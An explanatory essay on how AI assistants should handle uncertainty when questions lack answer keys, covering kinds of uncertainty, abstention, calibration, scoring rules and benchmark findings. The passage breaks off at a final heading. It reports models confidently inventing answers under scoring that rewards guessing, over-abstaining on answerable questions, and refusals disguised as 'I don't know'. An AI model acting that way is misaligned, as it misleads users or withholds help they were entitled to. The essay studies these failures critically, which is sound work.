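# What "I don't know" should mean when a question has no answer key

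## What "I don't know" reports, and how an answer key can be missing

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to write plausible text. For some questions, an assistant's best reply is a version of "I don't know". Researchers use the term "abstention" for declining to give a definite answer because of uncertainty. They have mostly trained and tested it on questions, such as trivia, that have an answer key, a recorded right answer to mark responses against. Many other questions that people care about have no answer key, and for these it is much less clear what an assistant should be telling its users when it says it doesn't know.

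Four examples cover most of the difficulty:

- What is the birthday of a certain minor official, say the deputy mayor of a small town?
- Will the central bank cut its interest rate at its next meeting?
- Does social media harm teenagers' mental health?
- Is eating meat wrong?

A model could reply "I don't know" to each of these questions, but the reply would mean something different each time. For the birthday, it means the date is on record somewhere and the model doesn't have it. For the interest rate, it means nobody has the answer yet, though people who watch the bank may have a good idea. For the question about teenagers, it could mean that researchers haven't settled the matter, or only that the model has a poor grasp of the research. For the question about meat, it is hard to say what it would mean at all.

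### Four kinds of uncertainty

The birthday is a case of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge and which more evidence or ability would reduce. A look at the town's website might resolve it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's own birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three tries, all wrong. Birthdays are hard for a model because they follow no pattern, so it can't work out one person's birthday from other people's and has to have learned the date from its training text. The same group showed in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) that, in a simplified setting, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model fresh from its initial training should make up an answer for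 at least a fifth of them.

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the world, and it remains even with all the evidence anyone can now obtain. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses the example of a fair coin, where no further context or training would let a model do better than giving heads a 50% chance. The central bank's decision is partly uncertain in this way. An assistant with a search tool can find some of what an outsider lacks, such as the latest inflation figures or what the bank's governors have been saying. But a shock in the week before the meeting, which nobody can look up in advance, could still change the outcome.

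The line between the two is less firm than these examples suggest. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, describe seven schools of thought on the terms and find that some contradict each other even in toy cases. Suppose a learner has worked out that a coin has either two heads or two tails, but not which. One school would say the learner's epistemic uncertainty is maximal, since the two remaining possibilities predict opposite results for the next toss. Another would say it is close to zero, because only two possibilities are left. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) calls the division too crude for language models.

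Language researchers also tend to put ambiguous wording under aleatoric uncertainty, as *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) does. That seems a mistake for an assistant, which can clear up a badly worded question by asking the user what they meant but can't resolve a coin toss that way. Kirchhof and colleagues make a similar point and conclude that the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" don't suit conversation. A rough version of the distinction is still worth keeping, because users can use it to decide whether to keep looking for an answer or wait.

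Doubt about eating meat is mostly normative uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what is right or valuable. It can remain when everyone agrees on the facts. Two people may agree about what pigs can feel and what farming does to the climate, and still be unsure whether eating pork is wrong. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) extends the term to doubt about whether there is a uniquely right thing to do, and argues that people ought to be unsure because other people, and the available moral theories, disagree so much. Such disagreement is a good reason for doubt, but it can't be the only one, since someone facing a hard choice alone can be unsure what is right without having heard an opposing view.

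The question about teenagers needs a fourth term, "contested". Uncertainty is contested when informed people continue to disagree about facts, values or both. The other three terms describe what is missing: an outcome that chance has yet to decide, a piece of knowledge, or a settled view of what matters. "Contested" describes the state of opinion, so it can apply alongside any of them. Uncertainty about the deputy mayor's birthday is epistemic but not contested. The dispute over social media is epistemic and contested, and it has a normative part because someone has to decide how much lost sleep or envy amounts to harm. The dispute over meat is normative and contested, with an epistemic part about what fish and chickens experience.

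### Ways a key can be missing

A missing answer key and uncertainty can each occur without the other. The deputy mayor's birthday has a key in the town's records, however unsure the model is. The European Central Bank's decision for December 2026 has no key yet, but there is little doubt that the bank won't cut rates, since most of the economists Reuters polled in November expected a rise (Ghosh, *ECB set for last rate hike in December*, 2026). An assistant that answered "I don't know" when asked about a December cut would be over-abstaining, which means abstaining when a definite or informative answer was available. A far better reply is "Almost certainly not, since most economists expect a rise."

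The reasons for a missing key differ mainly in what, if anything, would supply one.

| Why there is no key | Example | What would supply one |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome has not happened | Will the central bank cut its rate at its next meeting? | The bank's announcement |
| The evidence does not settle the matter | Does social media harm teenagers' mental health? | Better studies, and a shared meaning of "harm" |
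| People share no standard for judging | Is eating meat wrong? | Agreement on which considerations count, and for how much |
| There may be no fact to find | Which is the nicer colour, blue or green? | Perhaps nothing |
| The asker left something out | Did Tom go with me? | A further word from the asker |

Forecasts are the mildest case of a missing answer key. The Bank of Canada (2026) will announce a rate decision on 9 December 2026, and nobody can check a forecast of it until then. The evidence on teenagers has no such date. More studies might settle the question or might keep giving conflicting results, and an assistant can't promise its user either outcome.

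It is harder to tell a missing standard from a missing fact. When people disagree about whether eating meat is wrong, the question may have a right answer and they may be judging it by different standards, or it may have no right answer. Philosophers dispute which is the case. An assistant that tells its user "nobody has worked this out" takes a side in that dispute, because it implies that there is a right answer. One that says "it depends on your values" comes close to taking the other side.

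*Don't Just Say "I don't know"!* (2024) gives the example of an asker who mentions a trip to the park last weekend and then asks whether Tom came too. The question is underspecified because it lacks information that only the asker can supply. Ordinary questions are often slightly underspecified. For example, someone who asks whether "the central bank" will cut its rate has not said which central bank.

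Amayuelas, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge of Knowledge*, classified such questions somewhat differently. They had crowd workers write 3,437 questions without definite answers, and sorted them into six groups: the future, unsolved problems, controversies, false assumptions, counterfactuals and ambiguous questions. But a question with a false assumption often has an answer key. One of theirs asks which city would hold the next Olympics "if Detroit hadn't been elected", and the reply that nobody elected Detroit would be correct. They also define controversial questions as subjective ones whose answers vary from person to person, and their example is "How do you describe happiness?" Putting the question about meat in that group assumes that it is a matter of taste, which many people on both sides of the argument would deny.

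### Abstaining, refusing, hedging and asking

*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) surveys research on abstention in language models, which it defines as refusing to answer a query and treats as a matter of degree. The designer of a system scores how answerable the query is, *a*(x), how confident the model is in its response, *c*(x, y), and how well the query and response fit human values, *h*(x, y), each from 0 to 1. The system abstains completely if any score is 0 and answers if all are 1. In all other cases, the designer chooses a rule for combining the scores, which can result in partial abstention.

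Under that definition, an assistant abstains when it says it lacks the knowledge, but also when it sets out several perspectives without preferring one, adds a cautious disclaimer, or declines because an answer could do harm. This makes sense in a survey that includes safety research, but it is too broad for working out what "I don't know" should convey. For example, when an assistant declines to answer a question about nerve agents, the user doesn't learn whether chemists know how to make them.

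Refusing on policy grounds means withholding an answer because of a rule or a possible harm, however confident the model is. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) divides refusals into those where the model cannot comply and those where it should not. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) has a separate category for refusals that cite guidelines or the provider's rules. Policy refusals and abstentions are easiest to confuse on moral questions. If a developer wants to stay out of the argument about meat and trains its assistant to say "I don't know" when the subject comes up, that response is a refusal worded as an abstention, and it misleads the user about why there is no answer.

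Hedging means giving an answer with less commitment. A speaker can lower the confidence, as in "probably not", or keep the confidence and claim less. Kalai and colleagues contrast "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn", and for Kalai's own birthday the vaguer reply would have been right. Hedges can also accompany other kinds of reply. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* treats hedges and apologies as additions that soften a refusal, separate from the refusal itself. Some replies are borderline, such as the survey's example of partial abstention, in which the model says it can't answer and then supposes what the answer might be. For the user, it matters whether the reply narrows down the answer, as "probably not" does and "opinions vary" hardly does.

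Asking for clarification is useful mainly when a question is underspecified. In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues count it as a way of abstaining. They asked three assistants what "PGGB" stands for, and each confidently invented an answer, where a reliable person would have said "I don't know" or asked for more context. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of abstention, likewise accepts a reply that points out what is wrong with the question. Grouping clarifying questions with "I don't know" is harmless for scoring, but they serve different purposes in conversation. An assistant can reasonably ask the user which central bank they mean, but the user can't tell it what the bank is going to do.

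### Calibration

A hedge can be checked if it includes a number. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the claims turn out true. Suppose an assistant gives fifty claims a probability of 0.8 each. If forty turn out true, the assistant is calibrated at that level. If only thirty do, it is overconfident, since claims it rated at 80% came true 60% of the time.

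A well-calibrated forecast can still be useless. If a central bank cuts its rate at one meeting in four, an assistant that gives a 25% chance of a cut before every meeting will be well calibrated but won't help users tell which meetings will bring one. This is one reason forecasters also use scoring rules that reward more informative probabilities. Measuring calibration also requires known outcomes, so it can't be done for questions such as whether eating meat is wrong, where no outcome settles the answer.

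### Where trained abstention came from

Abstention is older than language models. In classification, where a program sorts items into known classes, engineers have long allowed the program to decline an item, which they call the reject option. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, date its study to 1970, and C. K. Chow did the early analysis. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) describes how it works. The designer adds "reject" to the list of labels and sets a threshold, and the program rejects any item whose most likely class has a probability below that threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, a program that sorts photographs into cats and dogs would label a picture it rates as 95% cat and reject one it rates as 60% cat. A higher threshold means fewer errors but more rejections, so the designer has to choose a balance.

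Chow assumed that the probabilities are fully known, but in real problems they seldom are, as *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out. A deeper assumption is that every photograph shows a cat or a dog. An error is a mismatch with the true label, so without true labels there is no error rate to trade off. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish rejecting an item because its class is ambiguous from rejecting it because it is unlike the training data. Neither covers an item where people dispute what the classes should be.

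Research on hallucination, the production of plausible falsehoods by language models, adopted the same assumption. Wen and colleagues describe SQuAD2, a 2018 reading test that includes questions the accompanying passage doesn't answer, for which the recorded answer is "unanswerable". They also describe a training method that replaces a model's wrong or uncertain responses with "I don't know", which requires someone to know which responses were wrong. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) makes the assumption explicitly, treating ambiguous questions and inconsistent labels in its data as negligible.

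The scoring reform that Kalai and colleagues proposed in 2026 has the same limit, because someone must still be able to mark each answer right or wrong. It does repair a real fault in the tests. Under ordinary marking a wrong guess scores no worse than "I don't know", so a model does best by always guessing. Kalai and colleagues would give 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and a stated credit *t* for abstaining. Guessing then improves the expected score only when the chance of being right is above *t*. If abstaining earns 0.75, the model should answer when it is more than 75% sure. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites recent large evaluations in which models remained poor at abstaining even on questions that can be marked this way.

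Adding questions without keys to a test doesn't by itself remove the assumption. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) lists several collections of questions about the future, unresolved science and philosophy. Amayuelas and colleagues mark replies to their questions by comparing them with stock phrases of uncertainty. This makes "unknown" the right answer, and a remark that the future is difficult to predict counts as correct. The standard measures in Wen and colleagues' survey use a human label for whether the model should answer or abstain on each question, and they count each response as correct, incorrect or abstained. A forecast that gives a rate cut a 20% chance fits none of these categories on the day the assistant makes it. To label the question about meat, someone would first have to decide whether an assistant ought to abstain.

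## Working out which kind of uncertainty a question carries

An assistant can't choose a useful way of saying "I don't know" without some idea of why the answer is missing. Anyone building or judging an assistant can sort most questions with four tests, taken in order:

1. Would a detail from the asker settle it? If so, the question is underspecified, and the assistant should ask for the detail or say which reading it has assumed.
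2. Would a better-informed answerer know? If so, the uncertainty is epistemic and the gap is the assistant's own. It should look the answer up or reason for longer. If that fails, it should say that an answer exists and where the user might find it.
3. Would all obtainable evidence still leave it open? If so, what remains is aleatoric, and the assistant should give a probability. If more evidence would settle the matter but nobody has gathered it, the assistant should describe the evidence so far and what is missing.
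4. Would people who agreed on every fact still disagree? If so, the uncertainty is at least partly normative, and the assistant should separate the facts from the choice between values.

Applying the tests in this order avoids wasted effort. Nobody can look up the answer to a question before knowing what it means, and there is no point in estimating a probability when a quick search would settle the matter. A yes to one test shouldn't end the process, because many questions carry more than one kind of uncertainty. "Will the central bank cut its rate?" may need a clarifying question, then a search, then a probability.

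### Where each test goes wrong

A detail is worth asking for only if it could change the answer in a way that matters to the user, and only if the user is likely to know it. Asking whether a detail would help, taken literally, would flag far too many questions. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a finding that 56% of the test questions in one collection of Google queries are ambiguous. For instance, the release date of the first Harry Potter film depends on the country. But most people who ask would be happy with the earliest date, and an assistant that replied "In which country?" would irritate them.

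*Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) suggests a way to automate this test. The model writes the follow-up question that would help it most and checks how many answers would fit. If only one objective answer fits, the model should search for it. If several fit, it should ask the user. If the follow-up merely rephrases the original question, the model has probably not understood it and should reason for longer. This is a sensible routine, but a search can't always find a unique answer. "How well do your father's kidneys work?" has a single factual answer, but it is in his medical notes.

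The idea of a better-informed answerer has been easier to study, because a larger model can stand in for one. <br>

In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) paired small language models with larger ones from the same family. When the small model was unsure of the next word, they counted its uncertainty as epistemic if the large model was confident, as it should be after "Vänern is the largest lake in", and as roughly aleatoric if the large model was unsure too, as it might be after "Vänern is".

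They then trained simple classifiers on the small model's internal activity to predict when the large model would be confident. These scored above 0.9 on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and perfection gets 1, so a model's internal activity holds some information about whether more knowledge would reduce its uncertainty. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that the method attributes all of the large model's uncertainty to chance. For example, both models might be uncertain about how social media affects teenagers because the research is unsettled, and the method would group that question with a coin toss. Two well-informed answerers may also disagree, and consulting only one would hide that the question is contested.

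The word "obtainable" in "all obtainable evidence" is a problem because whether data can reduce an uncertainty depends on which data someone is able to collect, as Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. The proof uses an abstract version of the following situation. Suppose a treatment either always works in people over 80 or never does, with equal odds, and results in younger patients have no bearing on which is true. A hospital has records only of younger patients. A doctor could not learn whether the treatment works in people over 80 from even a million more of these records, but could find out by treating one patient over 80.

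The standard mathematical measure classes all of this uncertainty as epistemic. But epistemic uncertainty is usually defined as the part that more training data would remove, and by that definition none of this uncertainty is epistemic. Young therefore splits epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data would reduce and a part that only a different source of data would reduce. When only a few records are relevant, more of the same data helps, but slowly. If one record in a thousand came from a patient over 80, the doctor would need on the order of a thousand records to learn much.

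New evidence can even turn chance into missing knowledge. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins and you want to know how the second one landed. Learning how the first landed wouldn't help. If you then hear that the coins match, the second is still 50% likely to be heads, but looking at the first would now tell you how the second landed. The test therefore works only if you specify who is gathering the evidence, how, and by when.

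Testing for normative uncertainty by asking whether people would still disagree if they shared every fact can miss the uncertainty or find it where there is none. The test misses it when a family agrees on the facts and everyone is equally torn about what to do, because they don't disagree. Two people who prefer different colours do disagree, even though neither is unsure. Nobody can run the test on a question like eating meat, because people never agree on every fact, so the assistant has to guess what would happen if they did.

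People also disagree about what counts as a fact. *Types of Uncertainty* (Bradley and Drechsler, 2013) describes ethical cognitivism, the view that value judgements express beliefs about objective normative facts. If that view is right, people who agreed on every fact would agree on the normative ones too, and the test could never find a disagreement. We can avoid this problem by counting as facts only what observation, measurement or calculation could in principle establish, which leaves the philosophical question open.

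### What a decision-maker can be unsure of

Bradley and Drechsler argue against representing all uncertainty by one set of probabilities over the possible states of the world, a common habit in economics and statistics. They distinguish three kinds of uncertainty by the nature of the judgement involved: normative uncertainty; empirical uncertainty about what is, was or would be the case; and modal uncertainty about what is possible.

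The statistician Leonard Savage described a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and doesn't know whether the sixth is rotten. She can add it to the bowl, break it into a saucer first or throw it away. Her uncertainty is purely empirical, because she knows what each action would lead to in either case and how much she would mind. If it had never occurred to her that an egg might be rotten, her uncertainty would be modal. If she couldn't decide whether a spoiled omelette was much worse than a wasted egg, it would be normative.

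Their scheme has two further dimensions. Uncertainty can concern the actual world or a counterfactual one, such as what would happen if someone took the other road. It also ranges in severity from mild, where a person has enough information for a precise judgement, to complete ignorance. Someone who has tossed a coin 1,000 times and found it fair can confidently give heads a 50% chance. Someone who knows nothing about the coin might also say 50%, but could reasonably refuse to settle on any number. An assistant that says "50%" in both cases hides a difference the user may need to know about.

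The four sorting tests don't cover severity or modal uncertainty, so an assistant has to check for them separately. It can ask itself how firm its probability is and whether the user has overlooked an option.

Bradley and Drechsler's main thesis is that people can often convert one kind of uncertainty into another, but only by making it more severe. For example, someone choosing between the violin and fencing might try to treat the choice as a factual question about which they would enjoy more. But their tastes will depend on which they take up, so there may be no settled preference to discover. Bradley and Drechsler admit that the thesis is a rough generalisation, but it is a useful warning for assistants. An assistant that replaces "Is it worth it?" with "What do most people in this position choose?" can draw on data to answer, but the user then has to work out whether they resemble most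 people.

### An operation at 80

Nobody could answer the question "Should my 80-year-old father have the operation?" as it stands, because it doesn't say which operation. The assistant should first ask which one it is, what other illnesses the father has, and what he wants. Suppose the user replies that he has been offered a hip replacement, has some heart trouble, is in pain, and can barely walk. All the medical details and figures from here on are invented.

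The next part is a risk estimate. The assistant searches and finds that about one patient in ten with his condition has a serious complication. It should pass on that figure and say which patients it comes from. Saying "I don't know whether he'll have a complication" would be true but would withhold the most useful thing it has found. The assistant should also estimate the risks of not having the operation, such as losing the ability to walk at all, since the choice depends on comparing the two.

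The family would also like to know how well he will walk afterwards. If the only trials enrolled nobody over 75, the assistant should say that nobody has good evidence for people of his age, describe what happened to the oldest patients in the trials, and avoid a precise number. More trials in 65-year-olds might not help, for the reason Young gives. The assistant should search properly before saying that nobody has good evidence, because "there are no studies" means something very different to a family from "I haven't seen any studies."

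Whether the prospect of less pain is worth a one-in-ten chance of serious harm and several months of recovery is a value judgement. If the father can decide for himself, the judgement is his. The assistant can still help by describing what each outcome would be like to live with and by asking what he most wants to be able to do again. It should also mention any alternative missing from the question, such as physiotherapy or waiting six months, since the family may think the only choices are surgery now or never.

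A good reply might then be: "About one patient in ten like him has a serious complication. I couldn't find good studies of how well people over 80 walk afterwards, so I can't give you a reliable figure. It's up to him to judge whether the chance of less pain is worth the risk. Has he said what he most misses doing?" This reply contains three kinds of uncertainty, and the user can do something different about each.

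| Part of the question | What it calls for |
|---|---|
| Which operation, and what does he want? | A question to the asker |
| How likely is a serious complication? | A probability, with its source |
| How well do people over 80 recover? | A statement of what the studies leave out |
| Is the benefit worth the risk? | Help with weighing it, without a verdict presented as fact |

### Whether the aleatoric–epistemic division survives conversation

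The source of uncertainty may be irrelevant to someone who is forced to decide, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) point out in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. If the surgeon needs an answer tonight, a one-in-ten risk is the same whether it comes from chance or from the lack of a scan. But if the family can put off the decision, they need to know whether they would learn anything from the scan.

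A more serious objection, from Kirchhof and colleagues, is that the terms don't suit conversations, because a conversation keeps changing which uncertainty can be reduced. Whatever is still uncertain looks aleatoric until the assistant asks another question or runs a search. They cite Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, who argued in 2009 that an uncertainty in an engineering model counts as epistemic until the modeller decides to stop gathering information, and as aleatoric afterwards. The two kinds are also hard to separate in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues report experiments in which estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty ranked cases almost identically, with correlations between 0.8 and 0.999.

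*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) criticises the division as it is used across machine learning, arguing that researchers use two words for too many different quantities. "Epistemic uncertainty" has meant both how unsure a model is about its parameters and how much more certain its predictions would become with unlimited data. These can differ, since a model can be very unsure about parameters that barely affect its predictions.

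The best reply comes from the same paper. Bickford Smith and colleagues propose to start from a decision and a loss function, which says how bad each outcome of the decision would be. Uncertainty is then the loss a person expects even when they act as well as their beliefs allow. The reducible part depends on a particular way of gathering data:

expected reduction = uncertainty now − average uncertainty after the new data

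Suppose the family want to predict whether the father will have a serious complication, and the loss is the squared error of the prediction. The uncertainty about a yes-or-no event with probability *p* is then *p*(1 − *p*), which for a 10% risk is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. A heart scan would put him, with equal chances, in a group with a 2% risk or a group with an 18% risk. The uncertainty in those groups is 0.0196 and 0.1476, an average of 0.0836, so the scan would on average remove only 0.0064 of the original 0.09. If there is no time for a scan, the reduction is zero. The scan could still be worth having, because an 18% risk might change the father's mind when a 2% risk would not, and a loss function based on his actual choice would account for that.

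Under this reply, a question has no permanent label, but an assistant can still make the judgement it needs to make about what these people could find out before they have to decide. Kirchhof and colleagues themselves accept that the two terms are useful for conveying a rough idea, as long as people explain what they mean by them.

### How well models sort

Models are much better at detecting flaws in a question than at identifying their own limits. Most models in the published tests have successors, so the pattern of mistakes is more informative than the exact scores.

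Liu and colleagues gave six models 650 cases in which the model lacked a document, lacked the ability to work out the answer, or faced an ambiguous query. The best model, Qwen2.5-72B, identified the cause 55% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 49% of the time. Llama-3-70B scored 41%, slightly above the 38% it would have scored by calling every query ambiguous. It nearly did that, catching 97% of the ambiguous queries but only 2% of the cases where it lacked the ability to answer. In one example, a user asks for the best yoga class in New York, the search returns pages about London, and the model asks whether the user meant London.

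In *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar imbalance using UA-Bench, a larger test with over 3,500 questions. They tested 18 models without search or other tools. For each question, a model had to give an answer, say the question was ambiguous or incomplete, or say the answer was beyond its abilities. They scored each of the last two responses with F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that falls when a model misses cases where the response is right or gives it where it is wrong. On knowledge questions, Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.0 at recognising flawed questions but 29.0 at recognising gaps in its own knowledge.

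On reasoning tasks, the ordinary version of Qwen3-235B scored 84.8 at recognising its own limits. The "thinking" version, trained to reason at length before answering, scored 0.0, although its accuracy was slightly higher. Ren and colleagues suggest that training for strong reasoning teaches a model to treat every problem as solvable, so when it can't solve one, it attributes its failure to the question. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 mini also reasons at length and scored 89.5, the highest of all the models on this measure.

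Models also misidentified why they couldn't answer a question. In one problem, they had to find how many chocolates Marissa and Ruiz make in total, given how fast Marissa works compared with Ruiz but not how many either of them makes. Models often introduced algebraic symbols and concluded that the problem was too hard for them, instead of pointing out the missing number. Another question was which joke someone removed from Wikipedia's page on dragons on a leap day before 2008. It has a definite answer, but models that didn't know it often called the question vague.

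Training can reduce these errors. Ren and colleagues rewarded models with 1 point for a correct answer or a correct label, 0 for saying they could not solve a problem that had an answer, and −1 for anything else. They trained the models only on mathematical problems, some rewritten to be incomplete or extremely hard. The score of a small model, Qwen3-4B, for recognising its limits rose from 23.3 to 53.5 on reasoning tasks, and from 7.6 to 20.7 on knowledge questions, which it had not trained on.

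UA-Bench is less informative about questions without an answer key, because it uses one label for everything that can be wrong with a question. "What do people who are born deaf hear when they think?" gets the same label as a sum with a missing number, but a clarifying question would help only with the sum. The test also allows only one label per question, so it can't represent a mixed question like the one about the operation.

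### Why one number isn't enough

Many systems calculate a single uncertainty score, without asking the model to name the source of its uncertainty, and treat a high score as a sign that the answer may be wrong. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tests how well this works when the source varies, using 539 sets of three matched questions. One question in each set has a single right answer, such as which football club was the first to win the European Cup, the Cup Winners' Cup and the UEFA Cup. Another has several answers, any one of which is acceptable. The third leaves out essential information, as in "Which club was the first to win all three of those tournaments?"

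The researchers compared 16 measures of uncertainty on five models. Some measures use the probability the model gives to its words, some use how closely repeated answers agree, some combine the two, and one is the confidence the model states when asked. They scored each measure by how well discarding the answers it rated most uncertain would remove the bad ones, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for one no better than chance. Averaged over the models, all 16 did best when lack of knowledge was the only source of uncertainty. The leading measure's score fell from 0.644 to 0.392 on questions with several acceptable answers, and to 0.427 when the test mixed ambiguous questions with single-answer ones. The score for stated confidence fell from 0.611 to 0.262 on the questions with several acceptable answers.

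A model can appear uncertain because it doesn't know the answer or because it knows several good ones. Suppose a user asks for an animal that lives in the desert, and the model knows four, each with a probability of 1/4. A measure based on the logarithm of that probability gives an uncertainty of log 4, the same score as a model guessing blindly among four answers, only one of them right. Measures based on agreement between repeated answers also fail to distinguish these cases, since the knowledgeable model may say "camel" one time and "scorpion" the next.

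Ambiguity makes a model look more certain than it should. When a question lacked a detail, the models almost never asked for it. They picked one reading and answered confidently, often with the same answer each time, so the uncertainty score stayed low. A system that abstains when the score is above some threshold would discard good answers about desert animals and accept answers to questions the model had misread. Moving the threshold would reduce one error and increase the other.

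When questions had several acceptable answers, 4 of the 16 measures did slightly better rather than worse on one model, and 7 did on another. But a smaller check on the newer GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 showed the same general decline. Better measures may narrow the gap, but a system still can't tell from a single number whether to search, ask the user or simply answer.

### When "not determined" is provably right

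People can often disagree about whether a model should have answered a question. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) avoids that problem by using formal questions about people's preferences, for which one can prove that the information given doesn't determine an answer. The paper tests GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model OSS-120B.

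Suppose someone ranks four items, A, B, C and D, from best to worst. The ranking doesn't determine whether they would rather have A and D together or B and C. A is better than both items in the other pair and D is worse than both, so the answer depends on how much better and how much worse. On almost every such comparison, all four models that Hosseini and colleagues tested chose the bundle with the single best item, even when the other bundle had 20 items and the favoured one had only 1. The models usually didn't mention that they were making an assumption. Giving credit for answers that did mention it hardly changed the gap between scores on these questions and scores on questions with a determined answer.

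A second set of questions gave the models comparisons between items and asked about a pair that those comparisons might not connect. If someone prefers A to B and B to C, it follows that they prefer A to C, but nothing follows about D. Claude and Gemini tended to commit to an answer even when none followed, sometimes by counting how many other items each one beat. GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B tended to stop searching too early and say there was no answer when a longer chain of comparisons would have given one. This is over-abstention, though it scores well on a test made up only of unanswerable questions.

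Offering "there is not enough information to decide" as one of several options helped on some tasks. It made Gemini better at spotting that no answer followed on the unconnected pairs, but it led Claude to choose that option even when an answer did follow. Letting the models write and run computer code removed their errors on long but answerable questions. It didn't help on the bundle comparisons, because the models wrote the same assumption into their programs and got every answer wrong.

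The operation involves this kind of comparison. The father might rank freedom from pain first, then staying in his own home, then avoiding hospital, but nobody could tell from that ranking whether he would accept a long hospital stay for a chance of less pain. An assistant with the models' habit would recommend whichever option offered what he ranked first, and the family might not realise that the assistant had guessed how much the rest mattered to him.

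## Whether one rule for abstaining can serve every kind

Models are poor at telling one kind of uncertainty from another, so a developer might prefer a rule that doesn't require them to. The rule usually proposed is that the model answers when its answer is likely enough to be right, and otherwise says "I don't know".

### Deriving the threshold

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses *c* points and "I don't know" earns 0. If an assistant's best answer has a probability *p* of being right, giving it earns on average

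*p* − *c*(1 − *p*)

points. This is above 0 only when

*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*)

so the assistant should answer above that probability and abstain below it. With a penalty of 3, the threshold is 3/4, or 75%. With a penalty of 9 it is 90%, and with no penalty it is 0, so the assistant should always guess. Adding 3 to each score and dividing by 4 turns a penalty of 3 into the version with 0.75 credit for abstaining, so the two schemes reward the same behaviour.

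The penalty for a wrong answer should reflect how much harm the mistake would do. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues point out that making up the meaning of an acronym does less harm than making up the weight limit of a lift. But test designers who penalise errors have usually done so only when marking, without telling the model beforehand, so it has no chance to adjust. Kalai and colleagues proposed stating the threshold and the penalty in the instructions, as some Indian entrance exams do. They also wanted this rule added to the tests developers favour, since nine of the ten popular tests they reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know".

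Their later paper shows how much the marking matters. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. Ordinary marking puts o4-mini ahead. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, GPT-5-mini would score about −46 per hundred questions and o4-mini about −210. With instructions to always guess, GPT-5-mini got slightly more right than o4-mini, 21.8% to 20.2%, so its lower score under ordinary marking came from abstaining more, not from a lack of knowledge.

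### The rule applied to four questions

The rule works well for the deputy mayor's birthday. A model with no information has a 1 in 365 chance of guessing the date, so with a penalty of 3 a guess loses almost 3 points on average, and the model should abstain. If it finds the date on the town's website and is 98% sure of it, answering earns 0.92 points on average, so it should answer.

Suppose the assistant has studied the central bank carefully and puts the chance of a rate cut at 50%. "Yes" and "no" would each lose a point on average, so the assistant should say "I don't know". The same is true for any forecast between 25% and 75%. A user who would have learned something from "70%" therefore gets the same reply that an assistant who knows nothing about central banks would give.

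Lowering the threshold doesn't fix this. With a threshold of 50%, the assistant would answer "yes" at both 51% and 99%, and the user couldn't tell which. A stated probability also lets people apply their own thresholds. Someone betting a coffee on a cut might act on a 70% chance, while someone choosing a mortgage might want 90%. A single threshold chosen by the developer can't suit both. Kalai and colleagues accept that right, wrong and "I don't know" are incomplete categories, but defend them as a practical improvement on right and wrong alone.

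The question about teenagers raises a different problem, because the rule doesn't distinguish conflicting evidence from a lack of evidence. An assistant might give a 50% credence to the claim that social media harms the average teenager's mental health, having read dozens of studies that conflict. It might give the same credence to the claim that a particular app does so, because the app came out last week and nobody has studied it. Under the rule, the assistant replies "I don't know" both times, even though in the first case it could give a parent useful information about what the studies found and why they conflict.

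With the question about meat, the trouble starts before anyone chooses a threshold, because "the probability of being right" could mean several things:

- If there are moral facts, it could be the assistant's credence that eating meat really is wrong. Nobody can check whether that credence is calibrated, so nobody can tell whether the assistant is following the rule.
- If "right" means matching what most people think, the assistant could look up a survey and answer with confidence, but it would be answering a different question.
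- If "right" means matching what the user would conclude after careful thought, the assistant has to predict the user, and should probably ask some questions first.
- If there are no moral facts at all, no moral answer can be right. The assistant would then have to abstain even on whether it is wrong to torture a child for fun.

A developer who applies the threshold to moral questions has to pick one of these, perhaps without noticing. The penalty is no easier to set, because people who disagree about meat also disagree about how bad a wrong answer would be.

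Underspecified questions cause a smaller difficulty. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about phones but means landlines. An answer about mobile phones might be accurate and still wrong for that user. Their definition of an error leaves out such cases because it depends only on the question and the reply.

### Whether models follow a stated threshold

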